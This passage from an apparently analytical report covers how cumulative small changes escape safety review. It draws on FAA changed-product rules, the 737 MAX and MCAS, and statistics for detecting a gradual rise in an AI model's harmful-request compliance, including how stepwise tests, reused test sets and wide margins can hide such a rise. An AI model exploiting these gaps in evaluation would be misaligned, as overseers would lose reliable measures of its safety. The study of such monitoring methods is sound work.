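| 5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | Significant; rules upgraded and count reset |
| 4% | 4.0% | 17.0% | Not significant |
| 3% | 7.1% | 20.5% | Not significant |
| 2% | 9.3% | 22.9% | Not significant |

### What enters the count

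An earlier change counts if its effects add to those of the proposed change, it lies in the area that the proposed change affects, and it came after the last upgrade of the rules for that area. Earlier changes do not stop counting after a set time, so a manufacturer cannot reset the count by waiting in the way that the developer in the twelve-update example could if the count returned to zero each quarter.

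The FAA keeps this count separately for different rules. In its example, a manufacturer derived the X-200 aeroplane from the X-100, and the X-300 from the X-200, and now proposes a change to the X-300. The X-100's version of one rule, on how well the structure tolerates damage, still applies because the FAA granted an exception when it approved the X-200. That exception let the manufacturer keep the older version for the time being, but it must now examine the combined effect of both earlier derivations and the new change under this rule. For rules that were updated for the X-200 or X-300, the count starts later.

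A weakness of counting backwards is that it takes effect only once the total has become large. In the weight example, the FAA has already approved the first two increases under the old rules by the time the third takes the total over the threshold. Under a further FAA rule, manufacturers that plan such a series should disclose all of it with the first application and describe its combined effect. The FAA then classifies the intended result rather than the first change. If it later finds that an application belongs to a sequence of related changes, it reconsiders the classification for the whole group.

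This rule removes most of the benefit of splitting a large change into small ones, as long as the FAA learns of the plan. If the small changes were never part of a plan, the backward count of earlier changes still applies.

### Where change can still escape

Dividing changes into groups is one way accumulated change can be missed. The FAA judges unrelated groups separately, so several changes with different purposes can all fall below the threshold for significance. For instance, new displays, a revised autopilot and a new operating procedure could each add a little to a crew's workload. The circular provides some protection, since its analysis of affected areas should reveal many interactions and a note to its tables warns that combinations of changes may alter a classification. The test for a substantial change also comes before the grouping, so it covers unrelated changes together, but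 its threshold is far higher.

Minor changes may also go uncounted. The eCFR defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on anything that matters to airworthiness, and the FAA may approve it before receiving any supporting data. The circular treats every minor change as not significant. But if a manufacturer could classify weight increases of 0.5% as minor, twenty of them would add 10.5%. Whether it could do so depends largely on how strictly the FAA reads "appreciable", which the definition does not quantify. A later application for a major change might bring the earlier increases into the count, because the applicant has to consider all previous relevant changes, but a series of only minor changes never leads to such an application.

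Counting also requires good records, which are harder to keep when several companies modify the same design. The FAA acknowledged in 2000 that airlines and independent modifiers would need data on earlier changes to judge whether a new change was significant. Combined modifications from different companies can also conflict. When a manufacturer incorporates several supplemental type certificates into its design, any further major change needed to reconcile them goes through section 21.101, but incorporation that needs no such change does not.

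An applicant can sometimes choose a baseline that avoids a later standard. The circular describes an airliner delivered without an interior, under a certification basis that predates the rule on crash-tested seats. Its first operator installs an interior that meets that rule. A later owner, whose kind of operation doesn't require such seats, can replace that interior and return to the certification basis of the unmodified aircraft, which doesn't include the seat rule. The new interior must not be a significant change, and the FAA must find the old basis adequate.

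Changes in weight, thrust and length are easy to add up because each is measured on a single scale. There is no obvious way to add up three revisions to flight-control software, or most changes to an AI model. When changes can't easily be added up, the aviation procedure relies on engineers to judge whether the original assumptions still hold.

### An upgrade of one area

The reset is easier to defend in aviation than in the stepwise trigger described earlier, because it follows a real examination. After a significant change, the applicant must show that the change and the areas it affects meet the latest rules, apart from any exceptions. Earlier changes in those areas then no longer rely on outdated evidence. But in the continued weight example, the aircraft ends up almost 23% heavier than the original while its count is 9.3%. Anything that depends on the total change from the original design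 can be missed if no upgrade has covered it.

A significant change does not require the whole aircraft to be reassessed. The 2000 wording was ambiguous because it required the "changed product" to comply, and "product" means an entire aircraft, engine or propeller. *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012), an amendment published in the Federal Register, replaced the phrase with "change and areas affected by the change". The FAA explained that it had never intended or applied the broader reading. Only a substantial change leads to anything like what this report calls a reassessment.

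As a result, one aircraft can be subject to several generations of rules. For example, a sample certification basis in the 2016 circular uses two versions of the rule on equipment and systems. Amendment 25-123 applies in the areas a change affects, and the much older Amendment 25-41 applies elsewhere.

The FAA left the unaffected areas alone because redesigning parts with a good record is expensive and can introduce new faults, and the cost may deter manufacturers from making improvements. When a new standard is important enough, the agency can also impose it on existing designs or on aircraft already in service, without waiting for anyone to propose a change.

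The Federal Register summarizes comments from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, which argued that a product should not keep outdated standards indefinitely merely because it was a modified product, and that even areas unaffected by a change should eventually have to meet the latest rules. Another commenter proposed a review every ten years for aircraft that stayed in production with such exceptions. The FAA declined, reasoning that the exception depends on a finding that the change does not affect the area, so there is nothing to review. That addresses whether the exception was correctly granted, but not the authority's concern that safety standards had advanced in the meantime.

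The British authority also wanted to count changes from the originally certificated design, but the FAA chose the latest certification basis instead. That choice later became contentious because of the Boeing 737. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) recommends a defined reference design for the test of substantial change.

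## The Boeing 737 and the dispute over a fixed reference design

### Four generations on one type certificate

The FAA certified the original Boeing 737 in 1967. Boeing followed it with the Classic models in the 1980s and the Next Generation (NG) in the 1990s, each time amending the existing type certificate rather than applying for a new one. It did the same for the fourth generation, the 737 MAX. The company applied for approval of the first version, the 737-8, in June 2012 and received it in March 2017. The MAX had new engines, structural changes to accommodate them, new winglets and electronically controlled spoilers. It also had a new software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

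Two of these aircraft crashed shortly after take-off: Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, MCAS activated and the stabilizer ended up far out of position. The FAA then asked NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to help review how it had certified the flight controls. This Joint Authorities Technical Review published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

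The reviewers concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule on changed products. The FAA almost certainly treated the MAX as a significant change. The reviewers mention modern design concepts that the MAX left out as impractical, and applicants need that exception only after a significant change. The aircraft's certification basis also contained "additional design requirements and conditions", which partly close the gap between an old rule and the latest one. The FAA committee's addendum of 2026 explains that these support exceptions for significant changes. The FAA did not treat the MAX as a substantial change, and the reviewers found that FAA staff had no doubt an amended certificate was enough.

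The resulting certification basis mixed rules dating from 1967 to 2012. About 40 regulations had exceptions. For example, the MAX met only some paragraphs of the latest rule on alerts that warn the crew of a problem. Boeing justified the exceptions mainly by arguing that the MAX was similar to the NG and that differences between the two could confuse pilots. This assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced NG pilots. But Air Canada, for one, bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX.

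The argument from similarity relies on comparing each new model with the previous one, and it can be repeated for every generation. If each model may keep an old feature because the previous model had it, the feature can outlast any number of improvements to the rules.

### What the reviewers blamed

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the process worked well for discrete changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, interactions between systems or human factors. Boeing showed compliance one change at a time, and most of its failure analyses covered only an individual change or subsystem.

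The rule focused on the change and "areas affected by the change," which left out parts that the change depended on. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing had carried the sensor system over from the NG, and MCAS did not alter it, so it counted as neither changed nor affected, even though a false reading could set off MCAS. The reviewers recommended that the FAA also examine areas *affecting* a change. Otherwise, an old component can become far more dangerous because something new depends on it, and nobody is required to reassess it.

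The reviewers also criticized the guidance on substantial changes because it concentrated on large structural changes and did not treat new software, or a new role for the crew, as potentially substantial. There were no criteria for deciding when the core of an old design could no longer support modern safety improvements. The 737 still had the basic electronic architecture of the 1960s, with a separate, loosely connected computer system for each flight-control function.

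It is harder to say how much the long series of amendments contributed to the crashes. A new type certificate would have required Boeing to show that the whole aircraft, including the crew alerts, met current rules. But Boeing and the FAA might still have examined MCAS under the same mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond, and approved it. The review covered only the flight controls, took about five months and did not require its members to agree on its recommendations.

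### How MCAS grew during development

MCAS changed considerably before the FAA certified it. Boeing first needed it for tight turns at high speed, where the aircraft might otherwise have failed the FAA's handling requirements. During flight tests, the company found the aircraft's behaviour near a stall unacceptable and extended MCAS to low speeds. Christopher Hart, who chaired the review, said MCAS evolved "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

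In Revision C of Boeing's software requirements, the table of values that controlled MCAS covered only high speeds. Revision D added values for low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing's safety assessment stopped at Revision C. The reviewers found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the later versions.

Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it saw no need to revise its safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds. It had also analysed a worst case in which one angle-of-attack sensor failed and the other gave false readings. That combination already counted as catastrophic before MCAS existed, so Boeing didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS. Catastrophic was the highest rating, so it couldn't reflect any further increase in danger. Boeing had not evaluated the failure of a single sensor, which MCAS made much more serious.

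Boeing's third assumption was that the crew would return the aircraft to balanced flight after each false activation of MCAS, so it concluded that several activations were no worse than one. The design assumed that a pilot would respond within about four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabilizer just over one degree in that time. But if a crew under stress undid only half of each movement, four activations would leave the stabilizer more than two degrees out of position. The FAA (2022) later listed repeated MCAS commands among the safety issues of the MAX, along with the reliance on one sensor and the extent of MCAS's control over the stabilizer.

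Boeing's probability estimate also depended on an assumption about flight conditions. The company classed a false activation of MCAS as hazardous, so its probability could be no higher than one in ten million. The assessment multiplied the probability of a system failure by one in a thousand, the assumed probability of flying in certain conditions, which allowed the system itself to fail with a probability of up to one in ten thousand. The reviewers objected that this was not standard practice. Any such factor also needs to be rechecked when a function begins to operate in more conditions, as MCAS did.

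The FAA could overrule Boeing's classification of a change, but it had little chance to correct these judgements because it knew too little about how the design had changed. Boeing did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the extension to low speeds, and it spread the description of MCAS over several documents, many of them revisions of NG documents. Its engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a version. The FAA at first kept the approval of the safety documents on MCAS for itself, then delegated it to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. Some 1,500 people worked in the part of Boeing that handled delegated work, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45. The reviewers believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

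### The proposal for a reference type design

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 117 required the FAA to form an international team to re-examine the process for amending type certificates. Congress also asked the agency to consider setting a fixed time after which nobody could amend a certificate, and listing design features, such as a new flight control system, that would rule out an amendment. Such a list would have brought back something like the automatic triggers that the FAA abolished in 2000.

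The team included the aviation authorities of the United States, the European Union, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan. Its conclusions are in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022). MITRE, a non-profit research organization, had assessed the costs and benefits of a fixed time limit, advised against it, and suggested identifying the standards most critical to safety and adjusting how far applicants could negotiate over each. The team reached similar conclusions. It also proposed that authorities review each new or amended rule and decide whether to set a date after which they would grant no more exceptions to it. This would partly meet the British authority's objection in 2000 that a modified design could keep outdated standards indefinitely.

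To test whether a change is substantial, the team proposed comparing the changed aircraft with a "reference type design", which is the design as first certified. A later version can become the reference only if the applicant shows that the whole aircraft meets every requirement in force on the application date, without exceptions.

The MAX could not have become a reference design in the form the FAA approved because of its exceptions. The comparison for a successor to the MAX would probably go back to 1967, since part of the certification basis still dates from then.

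### The committee's counterproposal

In April 2024 the FAA set up an advisory committee consisting mainly of manufacturers, trade associations and companies that modify aircraft. The committee's reply, the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), acknowledges that existing guidance on which design to compare a change with is missing, confusing or contradictory. Applicants had usually compared a change with the baseline product, which could be a recent version. The international team held that the original intent was to compare it with the original design or a later one that had undergone a complete investigation.

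The committee generally opposed a reference separate from the baseline product. It nevertheless drafted a test in case the authorities adopted one. A change to a transport aeroplane, or an accumulation of changes, would be substantial if it affected at least three of these five characteristics:

| Characteristic | What would count |
|---|---|
| Main configuration or construction | For example, moving the wing from low to high, or replacing an all-metal airframe with an all-composite one |
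| Airframe dimensions and structure | Any one of: fuselage length changed by more than 40%; fuselage circumference by more than 20%; exposed wing area or either tail area by more than 30%; wing sweep by more than 5°; or a major structural rearrangement |
| Systems | Accumulated changes with extensive effects on the overall architecture or on critical parts of the crew's interface with the aircraft |
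| Propulsion | Engines that work on a different principle |
| Thrust or weight | A change of more than 45% in thrust, maximum takeoff weight or both |

The systems criterion addresses the reviewers' complaint about software and the role of the crew. But a change must also have the other two characteristics to count as substantial, so new software alone could not qualify, however much it altered the way pilots fly the aircraft.

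The test is also hard to meet through growth in size. The large jet that the FAA cited in 1997, about 40% longer and 92% heavier than the first model, would meet the weight criterion and perhaps the dimensions criterion. It would still need to meet a third, such as extensive changes to its systems, for the changes to count as substantial. Several large changes in dimensions would count only once because they fall under the same criterion.

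The committee did accept anchored counting for the lower threshold, a significant change. In its example, a manufacturer adds a row of seats and raises the maximum takeoff weight by 9%, then updates the cockpit displays, then raises the weight by another 10%. The FAA would add the two increases and assess 19% (19.9% with compounding), as in its 12% example, even though the baseline for the last step is the version with the new displays. The dispute is therefore about where the count should begin for a substantial change.

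### More references and more exceptions

The committee argued that using a single reference assumes a linear history, with every model descending from one original. Manufacturers often develop a design in several branches, so the committee wanted to allow several references on one certificate. Engineers would then compare each new model with the reference on its own branch.

An additional reference lets a design keep growing. If an aircraft becomes 40% heavier, becomes a new reference, and then gains another 40%, neither step passes the 45% criterion, but the final version is 96% heavier than the original. This reset is sound if the manufacturer has shown that the whole intermediate aircraft meets current rules. In 2024, however, the committee wanted to let a reference keep some older rules, provided that the applicant showed the design met the safety objectives of the latest ones. It argued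 that a ban on exceptions would discourage manufacturers from carrying out complete investigations before they had to. But without the ban, an old rule could pass from one reference to the next, as old rules did through the generations of the 737.

The committee also proposed that some changes never require a new type certificate. These included changes needed to correct an unsafe condition, to meet environmental rules or to convert an aircraft for a special use such as firefighting. Applications submitted within five years of the new rule would also be exempt. The last exemption covered any other change the FAA found acceptable, which would let the agency waive the test altogether.

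Manufacturers of designs already beyond the threshold, or close to it, could still increase thrust, weight, wing area and similar quantities by up to 10% each. The committee calls this further relief "value-limited", which suggests a total of 10% for each quantity. If each new application instead received its own 10%, the relief would be a stepwise trigger with no overall limit. The committee also wanted to let manufacturers turn some of these designs into new references, but accepted that this would need further justification.

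### Drift or discouragement

A fixed reference prevents the starting point from moving forward with each approval. In its request for relief, the committee expected many approved products to be very near or over the new threshold, which suggests that the problem is common. Under the old interpretation, these products had reached that point through a long series of amendments without a new certificate.

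The committee objected mainly that measures such as weight and thrust are poor guides to how much of the old evidence still holds. Airbus increased the weight and thrust of its single-aisle family by about 30% with no airframe or system changes beyond a longer fuselage. The increase reached 87% for the Cessna 560XL business jet, whose fuselage and wingspan also grew by about 20%. Neither required a substantially complete investigation. A limit low enough to catch major changes in one design could therefore stop harmless growth in another. The international team had also recognized that a fixed percentage could be unfair, because only some manufacturers leave room for growth in the original design.

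These cases show that no single percentage suits every aircraft. They are weaker evidence that neither aircraft needed a complete investigation, because the decisions came from the practice the reform was meant to correct. If the FAA and applicants had mostly compared each version with a recent baseline, they would have found few substantial changes even in designs that had changed greatly overall.

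The committee's argument that a fixed reference would discourage safety improvements is plausible. Once a design has passed the threshold, even a useful modification might require a new certificate. The design would then have to meet current rules on noise, emissions and fuel efficiency as well as safety, and the committee warned that some applicants would be unable to do so. A manufacturer might therefore leave the aircraft as it was. For example, a more powerful engine can help a small aeroplane climb over obstacles but exceed a limit on power. However, the committee's members would pay much of the cost of new certificates, and the committee gave examples but no estimate of how many safety improvements a fixed reference would prevent. An exception for changes shown to improve safety would meet much of the objection while keeping the fixed reference.

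### The 2026 compromise

The committee's FAA addendum of July 2026 moves closer to the authorities' position on exceptions. It would require the whole of a new reference to meet the airworthiness standards of a single date, with no reversion to earlier versions. In return, that date could be the original application date for the changed model, even if the project overran and the FAA applied later rules to the model's own approval. In one example, a manufacturer applies in February 2023 and a delay moves the effective application date to February 2025. The changed and affected areas must meet the 2025 rules, apart from any exceptions, but the reference needs to meet only the 2023 rules.

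In another example, the FAA approves a model with exceptions that let it meet older versions of three rules on fire extinguishers and cargo compartments. The manufacturer then makes two changes that bring those areas up to the standard of the rest of the aircraft, and the updated version qualifies as the reference. If the evidence for an old approval no longer exists, the manufacturer has to recreate it. The certificate's public data sheet would identify the reference and record its key measurements, so later applicants would know what to compare their designs with.

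Other parts of the addendum would make the test for substantial change harder to trigger. In 2024 the committee proposed comparing every major change with the reference, but it now proposes doing so only when a change is already significant. A series of software and cockpit changes could therefore transform an aircraft's systems without any comparison with the reference until one of them was significant. The addendum also redefines a substantially complete investigation as one in which the manufacturer has to re-establish nearly all of the existing evidence, rather than most of it.

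In its *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2026), the FAA extended the committee's mandate from 31 March 2026 and asked for any necessary amendments to section 21.19. The reference type design was still only a proposal in July, when the committee introduced its definition of the term with "If the FAA proceeds with a revision".

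## Detecting a slow decline with noisy tests

Engineers can weigh an aircraft almost exactly, but developers can only estimate how often an assistant complies with harmful requests. They send it a sample of such requests and count how many it complies with. The estimate varies from sample to sample, and this sampling error can easily exceed the effect of one update.

### Sampling error in the twelve-update example

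Suppose the developer in the twelve-update example tests each version on 1,000 harmful requests. At a true compliance rate of 1.0%, it expects ten harmful answers, but seven or thirteen would be unremarkable. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance variation. For the difference between two versions with true rates p₁ and p₂, each tested on its own sample of n requests, it is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

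For the first update, this standard error is 0.48 percentage points, so the real rise of 0.3 points is about 0.6 standard errors. A conventional one-sided test raises an alarm when the measured rise exceeds 1.64 standard errors, which limits false alarms to 5% of unchanged versions. It would detect the first update's rise about 16% of the time. Later updates are harder to detect because the standard error grows with the rate.

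| Update | True rate | Rise over previous version (standard errors) | Rise since full assessment (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 3.4% | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 4.6% | 0.3 | 4.9 |

Over the twelve updates, the stepwise test would raise 1.4 alarms on average, compared with 0.6 if nothing had changed. A developer who saw a single alarm could reasonably attribute it to chance. Noise can also push a measured step past the 1.0-point threshold. The chance of this is about 22% at the twelfth update, but it would be 14% even if the rate had stayed at 4.6%. A retest would usually give a figure below the threshold.

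The developer would need to test about 15,600 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the first rise, and about 58,000 to have the same chance of detecting the last. A few hundred would be enough to detect the whole increase from 1.0% to 4.6%.

The stepwise results still contain the information needed to see the decline. If r₀, r₁, …, r₁₂ are the measured rates, then

(r₁ − r₀) + (r₂ − r₁) + … + (r₁₂ − r₁₁) = r₁₂ − r₀.

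When a developer adds up the measured changes between successive versions, each intermediate version's result is added once and subtracted once, so its error cancels. The sum has a standard error of 0.73 points, the same as a direct comparison of the last version with the first. This works only if the developer reuses each version's result in the comparisons with the versions before and after it. If the developer retests both versions at every step, the errors no longer cancel, and the sum has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

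But in an anchored comparison, a chance error in measuring the assessed version distorts every later comparison. Testing that version more heavily reduces this error. Ideally, this happens during the assessment, since the supplier may later withdraw the version.

Sampling error also matters when a rule depends on statistical significance. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's medical device regulator treats retraining on new data as a major change if performance differs significantly from its level at the last registration. This fixed baseline is a strength, but a difference is less likely to reach significance in a small test. Unless the regulator also sets a minimum sample size, a manufacturer that uses a smaller test is less likely to need a new review.

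### Non-inferiority tests

Non-inferiority tests are a standard way for medical statisticians to avoid rewarding small samples. The investigators set a margin M, the largest loss they would tolerate, and their null hypothesis is that the new treatment is worse than the old one by at least M. They accept the new treatment only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below M. A small trial usually fails this test because its confidence interval is wide.

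Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, calculates the margin for bivalirudin, a drug used during procedures to open coronary arteries. It caused less major bleeding than the standard drugs, so doctors might accept slightly weaker protection against death, heart attack and urgent repeat procedures. In earlier trials, the odds of these events were 1.82 times as high without the standard drugs, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.40 to 2.32. Fleming cautiously uses the lower end, 1.40, and requires the new drug to preserve half of that benefit. On a logarithmic scale, this gives a margin of 1.19, roughly the square root of 1.40. In a trial of nearly 6,000 patients, the odds on bivalirudin were 1.09 times those on the standard drugs, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.32. Because 1.32 is below 1.40 but above 1.19, by this method bivalirudin was better than no such drug,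 but the trial did not show that it kept half the benefit.

Halving a non-inferiority margin roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* notes that investigators may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of huge trials.

The margin allows a new drug to be somewhat less effective than the one it is tested against, so losses can accumulate over a series of trials. If each new drug preserves exactly half the effect of the one before, the third successor has an eighth of the original effect. Statisticians call this decline bio-creep. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises this concern for coronary stents and heart valves when manufacturers test each generation only against the previous one. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing margins at least partly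 on the original trials against placebo.

More data doesn't prevent bio-creep. Suppose the developer in the twelve-update example ran a stepwise non-inferiority test with a margin of 1.0 point and 20,000 requests per version. Each update would have at least a 96% chance of passing, because each true rise is smaller than the margin. With 1,000 requests, the first update would pass about 43% of the time and the last about 19%. The smaller test would block more of the decline, but also many harmless updates.

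To study how often bio-creep happens with drugs, Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated series of eleven trials in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2010). Each series began with a trial against placebo, followed by ten non-inferiority trials, with 500 patients on each treatment. They counted bio-creep only when a series led to the approval of an ineffective or harmful drug. It was rare unless a given drug's effect changed between trials. In one scenario with such changes, the share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last.

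Those results give limited reassurance about software. In the simulations, investigators mostly compared each new drug with the approved drug that had the best estimated effect, while a stepwise trigger compares each new version with the one before it, even if an earlier one was better. A system can also become much less safe without becoming useless.

The problem of changing effects does apply to AI systems. In Fleming's example, a trial compares a new antibiotic with vancomycin where many infections have become resistant to vancomycin. The two drugs may look equally effective when neither works. Similarly, if attackers find a method that works on every version of an assistant, comparing the new version with the old one will show no difference.

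Careless testing also tends to hide differences. If 10% of patients in a trial switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. Similarly, a developer could miss a decline if some of its test requests accidentally reached the old version.

### Approval policies for updates to medical software

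Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, studied bio-creep in software that keeps learning after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed letting manufacturers agree on a procedure in advance and then release updates under it without further review. The proposal did not specify how to decide which updates to approve, so the study compared several policies.

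The simulated software diagnoses a condition. Its performance has two measures, sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition whom it identifies) and specificity (the share without the condition whom it clears). An update is acceptable relative to an earlier version if it is no more than 5 points worse on either measure and better on at least one. Each approval requires a hypothesis test to reject the assumption that the update is unacceptable. The test uses only data from patients seen after the manufacturer proposed the update, because the manufacturer may have trained the update on all the earlier data.

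| Policy | What it compares an update with | Limit on errors across updates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing; it rejects every update | Not needed |
| Blind | Nothing; it approves every update | None |
| Reset | The version approved last | None |
| Baseline | The original version | None |
| Bad approval count (BAC) | All previously approved versions | At most 0.2 expected bad approvals in a moving window of 15 time steps |
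| Bad approval and benchmark ratios (BABR) | Earlier approved versions, plus a separate test for real improvement | A limit of 0.2 on each of two ratios of errors to proven improvements |

Reset and Baseline run each test at the 5% level, so their errors accumulate as the number of tests grows. BAC instead has an error budget of 0.2. Each new test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the test leaves the window. If BAC divided the budget evenly among 15 tests, each would run at a level of about 1.3%. Without the window, the budget would have to last forever, eventually leaving almost nothing for later updates, including good ones.

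BAC also counts an approval as bad if the update is unacceptable relative to *any* version approved earlier. This definition covers bio-creep as well as ordinary false positives. Before approving an update, the policy tests it against the earlier versions from oldest to newest. It stops at the first failure, which allows it to run each test at the full level assigned to that update.

BABR lets a manufacturer regain some of its error budget when a version is demonstrably better than the previous benchmark and so becomes the new one. The policy limits the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks, and applies a similar limit to benchmarks awarded in error. Dividing by the number of approvals would be easier to exploit, since a manufacturer could raise that number by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other.

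### What the simulations found

The first simulation is designed to cause bio-creep. Each proposed update is 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the manufacturer alternates which measure gets worse. Every update is therefore acceptable compared with the previous version, but any two successive updates lower both measures. In the second simulation, proposals improve for 15 time steps and then alternate between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. Feng, Emerson and Simon's 2019 preprint of the study gives the averages over 50 runs.

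| Policy | Steady decline: versions approved | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: versions approved | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.0 | 78.8% | 1.0 | 69.7% |
| Baseline | 2.2 | 77.9% | 43.4 | 74.9% |
| Reset | 9.9 | 71.5% | 3.7 | 80.1% |
| BAC | 2.0 | 77.8% | 2.9 | 79.9% |
| BABR | 1.9 | 77.7% | 2.9 | 79.9% |

The counts include the original version. Under steady decline, Reset lost 7.3 points of sensitivity, more than the 5-point margin for a single update, and almost as much specificity. The final version would miss 73 more of every 1,000 patients with the condition than the original would. The policies that looked further back lost only about a point.

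When the quality of proposals rose and fell, comparison with the original (Baseline) did worse than stepwise comparison. Baseline approved almost any proposal that was better than the weak first version, so part of the earlier improvement was lost. A return to the original level is acceptable if the trigger is meant to check whether a system is still as safe as when assessors accepted it, but it may not be if users have come to rely on the improved version.

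Guarding against bad approvals also delays good ones. In a third simulation, the manufacturer retrained its model as patient data accumulated, and nearly every update helped. All the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity between 95% and 96%, but average sensitivity over the whole period was 92.2% under Blind, 84.0% under Reset and 82.5% under BAC, because the stricter policies took longer to approve the improvements. In a fourth simulation, with large improvements at every step, BAC's average sensitivity was 75.3%, compared with 79.0% for Blind, although the final versions were equally good.

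The last simulation let performance vary over time. When the proposed version was always worse than the current one, BAC still controlled its errors. But when the better version alternated between the two, BAC approved updates that performed well on recent data but badly afterward. It finished with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original version. Relying on a statistical guarantee that assumes stable conditions can therefore leave users worse off than not updating.

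Feng and colleagues acknowledge that BAC and BABR cannot control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. They suggest that a regulator who wants both lasting control and fast approval of good updates may need a process that is not fully automatic. For example, experts could comprehensively analyze the system every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates and limiting change in between.

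Two discussions published alongside the study, one by Pennello, Sahiner and colleagues (2021) at the FDA and one by Sherri Rose (2021), raised real-world difficulties. In their *Rejoinder* (2021), Feng, Emerson and Simon agree that the work needs substantial extension before anyone can say whether such policies are safe to use. They maintain their narrower finding that a harmless-looking policy can allow bio-creep even when the data are representative and conditions are stable.

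A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), addresses the assumption of stability by designing approval policies meant to control errors while the patient population changes.

### Using the same test set again

These policies need new data for every update. The FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, a joint project with the University of California, San Francisco, acknowledges that assembling a new test set each time may be impractical, particularly when updates are minor or frequent. A developer is then likely to reuse the old set. The developer learns something about that particular set from each result, and later versions can end up fitting its peculiarities.

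This can happen even if the developer learns only whether each update passed. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer that started with the best possible model, so any change could only make it worse. The developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases, and whenever one passed, it pushed further in the same direction. At least one inferior version was approved in 75% of the runs when each test used a 10% significance level with no correction for reusing the data. By the end, the tests showed an improvement of at least 0.02 in the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, but the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

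One correction treats the developer's possible choices as a branching tree. After each result, the developer can propose one change if the last one passed and another if it failed, so 15 rounds allow 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error evenly among them. With a total of 10%, each test would have to meet a significance level of about 0.000003, so few real improvements could pass.

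Feng and colleagues' procedures waste less of this allowance. When an update passes, they transfer its share of the permitted error to later tests. They also account for the similarity between successive models, whose test results tend to rise and fall together. In the most effective version, the developer specifies in advance how it would update the model if it ignored the test results, and the procedure uses the resemblance between the planned and actual updates. All the corrected procedures kept the probability of approving any inferior version to the intended 10%.

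A second simulation used 800 test cases and 15 updates, most of which were improvements. The plain Bonferroni correction approved two on average, while the most effective procedure approved 5.5 and reached an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.75. The procedures ranked in the same order on intensive-care records, where the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure half an hour ahead.

The same danger applies to a fixed set of harmful requests. If engineers correct each failure they see in the set, the measured compliance rate may stay at 1.0% while the rate on new requests rises. An anchored comparison would show no change, because both measurements use the set the engineers have been working on. Safety tests often reveal far more than a pass or a fail, including the individual answers, so they usually lack the protection that comes from releasing one result at a time.

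### Cumulative sum charts

Manufacturers faced a similar problem long before software updates, when a machine slowly went out of adjustment. The usual control chart raised an alarm only if a single measurement was far from its target. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a chart that accumulates small deviations:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), starting from S(0) = 0.

Here x(t) is the latest deviation, k is an allowance subtracted each time, and the chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance stops ordinary noise from building up in S. The maximum keeps S from going below zero, so a long run of good results can't offset a later decline.

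In the twelve-update example without noise, if x(t) is the rise over the previous version, k = 0.15 and h = 1.0, then S grows by 0.15 at each update. It reaches 0.90 at the sixth update and 1.05 at the seventh, which sets off the alarm at a compliance rate of 3.1%. This is slower than the simple anchored comparison, which passes its threshold at the fourth update, because at each update the chart subtracts k, which is half of the rise.

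If the rate rose by only 0.14 points per update, S would stay at zero indefinitely. In a chart built on successive differences, k therefore acts as a threshold on each update. The chart also gains little from accumulating many measurements, because the intermediate ones cancel out and S depends only on the current measurement and an earlier low point.

Defining x(t) as the current rate minus the accepted rate of 1.0% solves both problems. The deviations in the example become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 points, and S rises from 0.15 to 0.60 to 1.35, which triggers the alarm at the third update. The test would also catch a rise of 0.14 points per update, because the second deviation exceeds the allowance. With 1,000 requests per version and a constant true rate of 1.0%, these settings would give a false alarm roughly once in a hundred versions.

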